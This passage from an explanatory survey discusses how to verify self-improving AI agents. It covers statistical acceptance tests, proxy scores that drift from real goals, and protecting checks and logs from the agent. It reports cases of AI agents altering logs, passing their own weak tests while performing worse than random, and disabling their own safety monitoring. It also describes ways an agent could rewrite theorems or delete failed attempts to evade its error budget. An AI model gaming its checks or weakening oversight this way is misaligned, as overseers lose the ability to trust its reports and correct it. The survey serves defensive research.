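TRUST did much better than its guarantee requires. On average, 2.8% of the changes it accepted failed to improve the agent's score on separate test examples, compared with 45.6% for a rule that accepted any higher validation score. But the agents' final gains were similar, averaging 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with the simple rule. Careful testing mainly prevented the agent from getting worse along the way, which matters much more if people use every accepted version than if they use only the last one.

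In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that statistical checks will eventually hold back progress. In one calculation, a system proposes a million changes, and its owner will tolerate one unsafe acceptance on average. A statistical check could then accept at most about 87 good changes, while a proof-based check, which never accepts an unsafe one, could accept about 500,000. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes are equally hard to tell apart throughout the run, so later tests are no more informative than earlier ones. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit but note that it may not apply if the owner collects more evidence for each test. The slow growth from 59,000 to 126,000 comparisons suggests that collecting more evidence could be practical where test data are easy to obtain.

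### When the score is a poor stand-in for safety

A perfect statistical test can still accept a dangerous change, because it shows only that the chosen score went up. Suppose the agent that maintains the pump is scored on 1,000 programming tasks, one of which tests whether it preserves the 20 mL/h limit. If a change helps it solve ten more of the other tasks but makes it fail the safety task, its score rises by nine. The Statistical Gödel Machine would correctly count this as an improvement in the score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't repair a badly chosen objective and sets no limit on rare, catastrophic losses. The owner could make the safety test a separate requirement that no gain elsewhere can offset, but someone has to know that the test is needed.

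The score and the real goal can also drift apart with no statistical error at all. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that a check scores under a time limit. In a version with ten tasks, the first program solves all of them, but too slowly to score any points. Each new program solves one more task quickly and gives up on another:

| Program | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved with enough time |
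|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 |
| After one change | 1 | 9 |
| After two changes | 2 | 8 |
| After five changes | 5 | 5 |

The check accepts every change because each one raises the measured score, yet the final program can do only half of what the first one could. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss. For other kinds of drift, the owner would need a different second measurement, such as safety tests that are not used to decide which changes to accept.

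### Keeping the check out of the proposer's reach

All these guarantees hold only if the proposer cannot edit the check, the specification or the record of results.

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied what happens when an agent controls the tests that check its work. Seven AI models wrote programs to play five Atari games, along with tests for those programs, and revised both over ten rounds. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but in 15 of them it played the real game worse than random moves would. This could happen without cheating, because the tests could repeat the agent's mistakes. A rule against weakening the tests did not help, and on Breakout four of six models did worse with it.

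The researchers then added a hidden audit that compared each new program with the current one in games the agent never saw. The agent learned only whether the new program had passed, and the audit restored the old program and tests after a clear decline. All six models finished with better Breakout programs than they did without the audit. Showing the agent the audit's scores lowered the results for five of the six.

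A fairer comparison, which gave four models the same number of attempts under each rule, suggests that most of the improvement came from restoring old versions. The average Breakout score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep a change, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. The audit also wrongly accepted a program in one run, scoring it higher than the old one although real performance had dropped from 17.6 to 13.8.

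The specification needs protection even when a proof checker verifies every change against it. *L3M* (2026) describes a system, written in Lean, that runs AI agents and lets them propose changes to its own code. The code will not build if a change breaks one of the system's theorems, but an agent could get around this by rewriting the theorem, so *L3M* puts the specification and the evaluation criteria under separate permissions.

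The record needs protection because both the score and the error budget depend on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating agent altered only the log, not the scoring program. An agent with an error budget could gain an advantage just by deleting its failed attempts. If the record showed its hundredth test as its first, the permitted error rate would be 2.5% instead of 0.0005%. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the budget records in a protected layer that no candidate can change, and they warn that restarting the system must not reset the count.

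Telling an agent to leave the check alone does not replace denying it access. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) limits access more tightly. The agent can change only the program around its language model and a small add-on to the model, and each change must pass a statistical test within a fixed error budget. This restriction makes the boundary easier to enforce but rules out improvements to the model itself.

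The check sometimes needs to change, for example when the hospital discovers a new hazard. The agent can suggest a new version but should not approve it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends running the old and new checks on the same fixed set of candidates and comparing their verdicts with independent results. For the pump, the set could include a correct version and the three faulty candidates, and the new check should accept only the correct one.

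Revisions to the specification also carry a risk of error. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) divides a single lifetime error budget among all revisions, so an AI system cannot increase the budget by proposing more of them.
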